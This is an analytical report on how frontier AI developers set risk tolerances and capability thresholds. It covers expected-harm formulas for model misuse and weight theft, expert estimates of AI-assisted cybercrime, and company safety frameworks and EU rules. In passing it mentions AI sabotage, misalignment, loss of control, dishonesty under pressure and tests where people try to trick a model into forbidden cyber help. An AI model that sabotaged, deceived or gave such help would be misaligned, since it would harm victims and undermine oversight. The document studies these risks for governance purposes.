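Developers also need to decide whether a limit applies to the total chance of a harm from any source (absolute risk) or only to what one release adds (marginal risk). Koessler and colleagues give an example of a marginal risk threshold, which limits the increase in the likelihood that criminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage.

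For misuse, a marginal limit, which caps the risk a release adds, is fairer to a single developer than an absolute limit on total risk, because the developer can't control the tools other people publish. If the yearly chance of a major attack is already 3%, an absolute limit of 2% would block even a release that helped defenders and reduced the chance to 2.5%.

Limits on the marginal risk from each model can let total risk grow without any developer breaching its limit. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% when neither of two similar models is available, and 3% when either or both are. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds no risk as long as the other is available. Together the two models have added two percentage points, but neither developer has used any of its limit.

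One remedy is to measure from a fixed starting point before either model came out, so that each developer has to count the two points. This can be too strict if a rival has already published its weights, because attackers will keep that model regardless of what anyone else does. A sensible compromise is to count a rival's published weights as part of the existing risk, but not its hosted models, which the rival can still restrict or withdraw.

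Theft differs from misuse because the developer controls most of the defences around its own weights. An absolute limit on the chance of theft therefore makes sense, and the developer shouldn't relax it just because another company has poor security. The invented developer's statement sets an absolute limit for theft and a marginal one for misuse.

### Whether a company may accept risk for other people

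If criminals use a company's model to attack a hospital, the patients bear a risk that they, unlike the shareholders, never agreed to. Koessler and colleagues mention the consent of those affected as another possible test of acceptable risk, but a developer can't obtain it when nobody knows whom attackers will choose. If acceptable risk requires consent, a company can't set an "appetite" for harm to others, because it can't accept the risk on their behalf.

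Corporate guidance on risk appetite can neglect the people who bear the risk. Rittenberg and Martens describe a company that ignored many health and safety rules because the fines cost much less than compliance. They criticise it for failing to appreciate that the government might shut it down, but they don't consider injuries to the workers. They also say that appetites need to consider shareholders' interests, and they don't favour a particular level. An AI developer could similarly neglect the people harmed by misuse if it set its misuse limit according to the lawsuits it expects.

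Koessler and colleagues argue that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they decide whether to train or release a powerful model. A company that releases one might, for example, accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone uses the model's instructions to acquire a biological weapon. Refusing to write the figure down wouldn't remove the risk, and it would leave outsiders with no figure to dispute. Withholding a defensive tool can also leave other people exposed to harm.

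This reply is right that a developer needs a limit, but it doesn't show that the developer should choose the level. Every driver imposes some risk on pedestrians, which doesn't entitle them to set their own speed limits. The reply also starts from a company that already has a model to release. A company that can't keep the risk to others acceptable may have the option of not building one.

Better calculations can't settle who should set thresholds, because thresholds involve value judgements. Participants at the AI Action Summit noted this and added that expressing thresholds as numbers can hide it. Under a limit on total expected harm, for instance, a loss spread across a million bank customers counts the same as an equal loss concentrated in a few hospitals. Koessler and colleagues point to American oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals, prisons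 and other places with vulnerable people. A developer could likewise set a lower limit for attacks on hospitals than for attacks on online shops.

A regulator has a better claim than a company to make these choices, since it acts under public law and can consult the people at risk. Its choices can still change with its leadership or priorities. In September 2025, Comptroller Jonathan Gould described work to "reset the risk tolerance for the federal banking system" (OCC, *Comptroller Issues Statement at Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting*, 2025). Because his statement was public, banks, customers and legislators could challenge him.

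If no regulator has set a risk limit, a developer still has to use one. It can treat its own limit as provisional and publish it with the estimates behind it, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It can also ask hospitals, software maintainers and others who would bear the harm to comment while their objections can still change the release decision.

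## Turning a risk tolerance into measurable thresholds

A developer can't measure the harm from a release in advance, but it can observe how the model scores on tests, how often testers get past its refusals, and whether hired attackers can reach the weights. To apply its tolerance, the developer has to work out which of these results would mean too much risk.

### Pairing a danger sign with a safeguard

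*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed tolerance. If a harm's severity is hard to quantify, the tolerance can describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. One of its examples is a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The developer then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. For the flaw-finding model, a criminal might get the model to help, find a flaw in a hospital's software, break in and shut down the hospital's systems. Experts estimate how likely each step is with and without the AI model.

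From the risk model, the developer derives limits in pairs. One limit in each pair applies to a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger such as a test score. The other applies to a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well safeguards work, such as how many requests a month get past them. Together they form a rule: if the model reaches this score, the safeguards must be at least this strong. In an invented example, Campos and colleagues suppose that a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The developer must then protect the weights to "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. (Their text has "damages below $500M", presumably a slip for "above".)

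Once a developer has fixed two of the three values (the tolerance, the danger sign and the safeguard), it can use the risk model to work out the third. Campos and colleagues say a developer that can't reach the required safeguard must pause development until it can. They also point out that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so developers may have to limit the model's abilities instead.

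A rule like this needs both a measured score and a numerical threshold to compare it with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for planning to measure accuracy on biology tests without saying what accuracy would be concerning. A developer with such a plan could get any score and continue without breaking its own policy.

The hardest part is linking a score to a harm. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing what others think. The experts might be asked which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. A test of such tasks would have a clearer real-world meaning than an ordinary benchmark. But Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that such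 links are still hard to establish.

Koessler and colleagues describe the risk tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among capabilities, giving larger shares to those it most wants to improve. Together, the shares cannot exceed the total budget. They give an example from American rocket launches, where regulators replaced three separate limits of 30 in a million with a combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly their sum.

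Most of this work can happen before the final training run. Campos and colleagues recommend doing it then, partly because safeguards take a long time to build and partly because a company under pressure to meet a launch date may be tempted to compromise.

### Which limit should decide

A developer's risk tolerance may conflict with the capability threshold derived from it. For example, the risk estimate for a new model might exceed the tolerance even though the model scores below the capability threshold. In that case, Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on the capability threshold because they consider it the more reliable of the two.

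A company can use its risk limit to detect when a capability threshold has become outdated, for example because many more criminals have started using AI while the model's score has stayed the same. If the estimated risk exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, rather than cancel the release automatically.

Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggest is too loose, if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. Campos and colleagues are stricter, because they treat the risk tolerance as a commitment. Koessler and colleagues' approach is more realistic because the estimates are so poor, but a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate it dislikes. To limit this, a company could tighten a capability threshold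 as soon as a risk estimate is high, but require outside agreement before loosening it in response to a low estimate.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model offers it through a hosted service and wants to estimate the yearly harm to outsiders. The figures are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Attempts a year to misuse the model through the service | 200 |
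| s | Chance that safeguards fail to stop an attempt | 0.02 |
| u | Amount the model adds to an attack's chance of success | 0.05 |
| L | Loss from a successful attack | $10 million |
| t | Yearly chance that someone steals the weights | 0.05 |
| M | Attacks a year with the stolen copy | 1,000 |

The expected harm is the harm from misuse of the service plus the harm from theft:

**Yearly harm = N·s·u·L + t·M·u·L**

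Attackers using the service make 200 × 0.02 = 4 attempts a year that get past the safeguards. Multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.2 extra successful attacks, which cost $2 million. Theft leads to an average of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 attacks a year, which produce 2.5 extra successes and cost $25 million. The total is $27 million a year, and theft accounts for more than nine-tenths of it because the service's safeguards don't apply to a stolen copy.

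If the developer's tolerance is $10 million a year, better refusals and classifiers can't meet it. Even perfect ones would remove only $2 million and leave $25 million. The developer has to make theft less likely. With $2 million already used by the service, theft can account for at most $8 million:

**t × 1,000 × 0.05 × $10 million ≤ $8 million, so t ≤ 0.016**

The yearly chance of theft must therefore fall from 5% to 1.6% or less. Even with perfect safeguards on the service, it could be no higher than 2%. Cutting the chance of theft by one percentage point prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, while cutting the safeguards' failure rate by one point prevents $1 million.

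Cancelling the release wouldn't bring the risk within tolerance either, because someone can steal the weights of an unreleased model. With a 5% chance of theft, a developer that only keeps this model on its computers already carries two and a half times the risk it tolerates.

The same formula produces the pairs that Campos and colleagues describe. Suppose experts have linked scores on a hacking test to values of u, and the safeguards still fail 2% of the time.

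| Score on the hacking test | Added chance of success (u) | Highest acceptable yearly chance of theft (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 | 9.6% |
| 60% | 0.05 | 1.6% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 0% |

A developer with a 5% chance of theft could hold and offer the model that scores 30%, but would need much better security for the one that scores 60%. Its capability threshold is the score between them at which u reaches about 0.019. For the model that scores 95%, misuse through the service uses up the whole $10 million, so the developer would need better safeguards as well as better security.

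### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes harms but not benefits. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says firms must also weigh how their models help defenders, since many cyber abilities are useful to both attackers and defenders. The developer can weigh these benefits when it sets the tolerance or compares forms of release, rather than in the formula.

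An average also hides how uneven the harm from theft is. In 95 years out of 100 there is no theft, and in each of the other five the loss is about $500 million. Meeting the tolerance means accepting a 1.6% yearly chance of that loss, and the board should see that figure as well as the average.

The formula counts only one year of harm, but a thief could use a stolen model for longer. If the model stays useful for three years, the expected harm from one year's risk of theft could be $75 million rather than $25 million. The formula also leaves out distillation and stolen accounts that are exempt from the normal safeguards.

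It also treats the values as independent, although attackers respond to what the developer does. Better safeguards on the service might persuade some criminals to give up and others to buy a stolen copy, which would raise M. Some people might also attempt attacks only because they have the model. For them, the model adds the whole chance of success, not just the 5 percentage points it adds for an experienced criminal.

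Finally, u measures marginal risk, so it may fall after each rival's release while total harm rises. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and notes that developers use different baselines, so their figures for marginal risk may not be comparable.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) attempts this kind of calculation with real estimates. It covers nine combinations of attacker, target and method, chosen with help from four cybersecurity experts. They range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to state spies stealing secrets. The others involve data theft, attacks that overload websites, sabotage of infrastructure, and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

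Each risk model multiplies together the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided an attack into as many as 14 steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. The steps include getting in, gaining higher privileges and copying data out. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the researchers multiplied together the chances of success at each step, given success at the one before.

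The baseline is the yearly damage attackers would cause if AI gave them no real help. For ransomware against small companies, the assumptions were 10 gangs that each make 200 attempts a year, a 6.4% chance that each attempt succeeds, and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to $102 million a year.

They then checked whether the gangs' implied income was plausible. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. Across everyone they think carries out such attacks, the total would be about $600 million a year, fairly close to a published figure of $813 million for ransoms worldwide in 2024. This kind of check takes little effort and can catch an estimate ten times too high, though probably not one twice too high.

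To add the effect of AI, the researchers used two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which was built from 40 real software flaws. They asked nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they had approached how each value would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and revised their answers.

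A single scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the researchers used human estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of expert and had one human expert look for implausible values. They combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the estimated ranges and multiplies the values together. This produces a spread of possible harm instead of a single figure.

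AI as capable as the best available in October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the amateur's invoice fraud. AI that could solve every task in both tests raised it much further. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the estimates for October 2025 AI probably understate how much the strongest current models could help an attacker.

Expected harm fell in the scenarios for state espionage and ransomware against large companies. This drop is weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers. The simulated experts did suggest that AI tools might mislead these attackers or slow them down. But the experts also gave narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

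These estimates are very uncertain. For ransomware against small companies, the human experts' estimate of the increase in harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. The two groups' probabilities differed by no more than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Even among the simulated experts, estimates of the number of gangs using October 2025 AI ranged from about 4 to 58, excluding the lowest and highest 5% of values. One human expert apparently ignored the value without AI and gave a figure three times lower than that value.

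Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as which kinds of attack defenders should prepare for first. A developer couldn't check the numbers against its own tolerance, because they are estimates of the difference between a world with AI and one without it, and so include the effect of every company's models. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted access. In the worked example, this would set s to 1 and raise the harm from misuse of the service from $2 million to $100 million.

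Multiples can also mislead, because the harm they represent depends on the baseline. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Doubling a crime that costs $102 million a year adds $102 million in annual costs, while doubling one that costs $1 million a year adds only $1 million. A developer should convert any multiple into dollars or percentage points before comparing it with a limit.

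In a separate survey, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts considered how the risk from worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, would change if a relevant AI capability became widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small. The experts also disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most, so even a good estimate of harm may leave the release decision open.

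### Objections to the numbers

Such estimates rest on very little data. Attackers rarely publish their failures, victims may not report attacks, and nobody has records showing how a test score translates into crime. Companies know how people use their models, while governments hold intelligence about attackers, so neither has all the relevant information. Yet cybercrime is one of the easier risks to estimate. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that some AI risks, such as losing control of a system, have no precedent.

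The same paper replies that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. This shows that a regulator can work with expert judgement, but not that experts can predict what criminals will do as well as they can estimate the risks of power plants. Murray and colleagues argue more convincingly that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "moderate" may not notice that one expects 4 gangs and the other 58.

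In a comment on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the nine models, one reader guesses that researchers would get better estimates by telling experts everything an AI model can do and asking them directly for the yearly risk. The reader doubts that researchers can learn much from benchmark scores about the potential impact of a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The objection is reasonable, because experts who have used a model know things that its scores don't capture. However, a single overall estimate doesn't show which safeguard would help most, and the experts would have to start again for each new model. A developer could use both methods and investigate any large difference between the estimates.

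Another objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its maker can't foresee them all or take responsibility for them. Koessler and colleagues accept this concern but think the limit should be narrowed rather than abandoned. They suggest focusing on single events that cause large-scale harm, where no other company between the developer and the harm could be held accountable.

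The most serious problem is that a company gains from a low estimate. In the worked example, an analyst who lowered every value by 30% would reduce the estimated harm from $27 million to about $6.5 million, because each part of the formula multiplies four values and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.24. The model would then appear well within the $10 million tolerance. Each value is so uncertain that no single change would look outrageous.

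Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. They also suggest having each assessor estimate only one step of the risk, so that nobody can easily aim for a particular total. Dividing the work this way helps against one biased analyst, but much less if all the assessors work for the company and know which answer it wants. Outside assessors are therefore the more important safeguard, and they should be free to publish their disagreement.

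A company has less incentive to underestimate risk if it uses the risk estimate only to set a capability threshold, because the estimate no longer directly determines whether a particular model is launched. Some incentive remains, since a low estimate still produces a looser threshold. The company would do better to set the threshold before training, when nobody yet knows which threshold would allow the model's release.

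### Choosing a safety margin

The developer needs a safety margin because even an honest estimate can be wrong. Koessler and colleagues think the margin should be larger for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. That supports a larger margin for theft of the weights than for misuse of a hosted service.

The developer should first make sure it has the right average. Murray and colleagues note that experts asked for an estimate tend to give the most likely value. If the true value could be far higher but only a little lower, the average is above the most likely value. For some of their estimates, Murray and colleagues use a simple formula:

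**Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6**

Suppose security experts think the yearly chance of theft is most likely 1.6% but could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%. The average is about 2.5%, which brings total expected harm to $14.4 million. This exceeds the developer's $10 million tolerance, although using the most likely value would have met it exactly.

The next choice is how confident the developer needs to be that harm will stay within the limit. A Monte Carlo simulation can estimate the chance that it won't, and how small that chance must be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a model that is over the limit is nine times as bad as holding back one that is within it, the developer should release only when the chance of being over is below 10%. At exactly 10%, the expected losses from releasing and holding back are equal, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. The figure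 of nine is a value judgement, so the board or a regulator should choose it before seeing the results.

A developer without a simulation can require its high estimate to meet the limit. In this example, the high estimate for theft is five times the most likely value. If that ratio holds, lowering the high estimate to 1.6% would lower the most likely value to about 0.3%. Harm at the most likely value would then be $3.6 million, which leaves a margin of $6.4 million. Reducing the risk this far is expensive, and defenders may have to wait longer for the model while the developer improves its security.

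Test results need a margin as well. Suppose testers try 150 times to get past the safeguards and never succeed. If the real failure rate were 2%, as in the worked example, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of this result, so the developer shouldn't assume a rate much below 2%. Real attackers may also be more skilled or persistent than the testers.

A capability threshold needs a margin that allows for improvement between tests and after release, when users may get more out of a model with better prompts and tools. If scores could rise by 10 points in that time and the danger begins at 60%, stronger safeguards should be in place at 50%.

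Analysts should report their best estimates and ranges, and let the board apply a single, explicit margin. If three analysts each double a different value to be cautious and the values are then multiplied together, the result is eight times their real estimate, and the board can't tell how much of it is margin.

Developers cannot rely on any margin on these values to cover a kind of attack that the risk model leaves out. Campos and colleagues therefore want testers inside and outside the company to look for unexpected dangers without a fixed list. They also want the developer to revise its risk model and both limits in each pair when testers find such a danger.

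## Where company policies and laws set the limit

A developer can use a formula like the one in the worked example only after deciding how much harm a year it will tolerate. Neither Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) nor OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives such a figure. Both describe abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then want, so outsiders have to infer how much risk each company accepts. Google DeepMind takes a similar approach. xAI has published numerical limits, but these cap how often its models misbehave in tests rather than how much harm the models may cause.

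| Policy | What triggers the limit | What must happen next | Who decides | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Help with chemical or biological weapons, possible sabotage by AI, or automated research | Anthropic carries out its planned protections and explains its reasoning; it must delay only in certain competitive situations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | In words |
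| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | In words |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | A "critical capability level" for misuse, automated AI research or misalignment | A safety case before release | An internal governance body | In words |
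| xAI (August 2025) | A test result above a numerical limit | Stronger safeguards before release | The company | In numbers, but for the model's behaviour rather than for harm |

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Four situations call for stronger protection:

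- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- A model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, one that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
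- A model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is automating the research.

None of the four thresholds in this policy concerns cyberattacks, so the flaw-finding model could break into well-defended hospitals without human help and still not cross one. Anthropic vets security teams before it gives them its strongest models, but no threshold requires this vetting because of a model's cyber abilities.

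For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every leading developer should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the service or steal the weights. It thinks this would probably require security that can withstand well-funded attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying ways an attack could happen.

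Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a reasonable argument against an absolute limit on misuse, but it is less convincing for theft, which depends mostly on Anthropic's own defences.

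The policy requires Anthropic to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also wait if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. If competitors are close and one of them has poor safeguards, neither rule requires a delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

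Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, analysing the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards and explaining whether the benefits justify it. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This at least makes a gradual rise in total risk (the "boiling frog" problem) visible.

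Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can choose some of the company's directors. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the report. This is a sensible extra check, because the marginal-risk argument can justify almost any release in a crowded market. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role is "major".

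Anthropic separates risk checks from business decisions less than the OCC expects of large banks. Its chief executive is one of the two people who decide, and also answers for the company's commercial results. Outside review could partly make up for this, but the policy requires it only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the trust asks for a review. Reviewers can publish their disagreement with Anthropic, but the policy doesn't let them block a release.

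The thresholds are also hard to measure, and none of them comes with a test score. The closest to a number is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which more computing power and better algorithms would normally have the same combined effect as a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February 2026 and says it has been difficult to put into practice. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) had already said that ruling out that a model had reached an older research threshold required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

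A vague threshold makes a safety margin hard to apply. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured in computing power, between a tested model and the danger level. Anthropic dropped the figure because it couldn't confidently predict the right size. A developer with the same doubt could instead choose a larger buffer, but it would then apply strong safeguards to some models that don't need them.

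### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

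In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a goal.

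OpenAI won't release a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the model is rated High for cyber capability, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large numbers of OpenAI staff use it. A model rated Critical must have safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. This earlier requirement is important for a model that attackers might steal before launch.

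OpenAI uses automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance to indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers these results alongside all the other evidence, including how reliable the tests are, and can ask for more work by experts. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

The Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Executives who want to launch can therefore overrule the group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, points out that the framework's sections on safeguards also don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

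On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra. It then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. A company that acts when it can't rule out a dangerous ability, rather than when it has confirmed one, gains a kind of safety margin, even if nobody can quantify it.

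By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The April 2025 framework does not set a sufficient refusal rate, so the results show a large improvement but not that Astra met a limit.

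The refusal rate also measures only one layer of protection. If classifiers and other safeguards stopped three-quarters of the requests that Astra failed to refuse, about 2% would get through, which is the failure rate in the worked example. If they stopped only a quarter, more than 6% would get through. To judge whether OpenAI was right, an outsider needs the combined rate and a limit to compare it with.

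The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework didn't specify them itself, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. *Path to Astra* said the safeguards needed to stop attackers from using the model to break into well-defended systems, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model took without permission. These are useful aims, but a standard also needs to specify how reliably the safeguards must achieve them.

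OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, to "evolve" the framework so that it covers safeguards throughout training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. Astra's Critical rating two weeks later was still based on the April 2025 definition.

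OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it moves from staff to customers. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and wants stronger evidence throughout training that models behave as intended. The two reviews could catch a problem earlier than a single check before launch. But OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, so it is unclear how often it will.

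### How the two companies' thresholds differ

Both companies set thresholds for AI that automates AI research, but these could lead to different decisions about the same model. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that makes a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only that the rate of progress double and that the increase be plausibly linked to automation. A threefold acceleration could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not this part of OpenAI's. However, a research agent with superhuman ability, which OpenAI treats as an earlier sign, might trigger OpenAI's limit first.

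For biology, the two companies are closer. Both set a threshold at the point where a model gives significant help to people with basic technical training. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is what a team would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines like these guard against the "boiling frog" problem, in which each model adds only a little risk over the last one and the total increase goes unnoticed.

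OpenAI may still lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. That last condition requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards, so the main limit is the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

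Neither company's definition of harm covers every attack that a reasonable board would want to prevent. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals across a country, killing 200 people and causing $10 billion in damage, the attack wouldn't count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, and it wouldn't clearly count as catastrophic under Anthropic's policy. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with smaller harms, and Anthropic has a separate usage policy. A developer that had only thresholds like these would also need a tolerance for smaller harms, such as the invented company's limit on attacks costing over $1 billion.

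### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs tests designed to give early warning before a model reaches one. For each level a model reaches, the company must prepare a safety case, which an internal body must find adequate before release. As at OpenAI, people inside the company decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

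Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, started from a list of catastrophic outcomes rather than model abilities. If a model would uniquely enable someone to bring about one of these outcomes, Meta would stop development. If the model gave significant help but wasn't enough on its own, Meta would hold back its release until it had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this a marginal test, based on what the model adds to what is already available, so it becomes easier to pass as other companies release capable models. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which abilities to track.

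xAI's framework of August 2025 set a limit that anyone with the test could check. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. A second limit required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it appears to believe when someone puts it under pressure.

Publishing such numbers in advance makes a bad result harder to excuse, but a limit on the failure rate doesn't limit the total expected harm. In the worked example, a failure rate of 1 in 20 would let through 10 of the 200 yearly attempts instead of 4, and raise the expected harm from misuse of the service from $2 million to $5 million. With ten times as many attempts, the expected harm would be $50 million, and the developer would still be within its limit. The failure rate also doesn't account for theft.

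### How researchers have scored these frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

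The researchers found that almost no companies set numerical risk tolerances, specified the AI abilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. The 52% figure is especially useful because it separates the gaps companies could close by copying one another from those no company had yet closed. The lack of numerical tolerances mostly belongs in the second group.

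The scores measure what companies wrote, so they are weak evidence of how safely each company behaves. A developer could raise its score by publishing a risk tolerance and then ignoring it, while one with good security but a vague policy would score badly. The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which added regular reports on overall risk. The criteria might reward those reports, but the rewrite also separated the company's own commitments from its stricter recommendations.

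### What the law adds

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company policies like these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This helps explain why the laws mainly require companies to state and follow their own limits, rather than setting a maximum chance of disaster as aviation regulators do.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore must set a limit for cyber risk even if, like Anthropic, it has no cyber threshold in its main policy.

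Commitment 4 of the Code sets out how a company must decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable tiers based at least on model capabilities, including one that its model hasn't reached. It may add estimates of risk. It must then explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. If any risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead with development, release or use.

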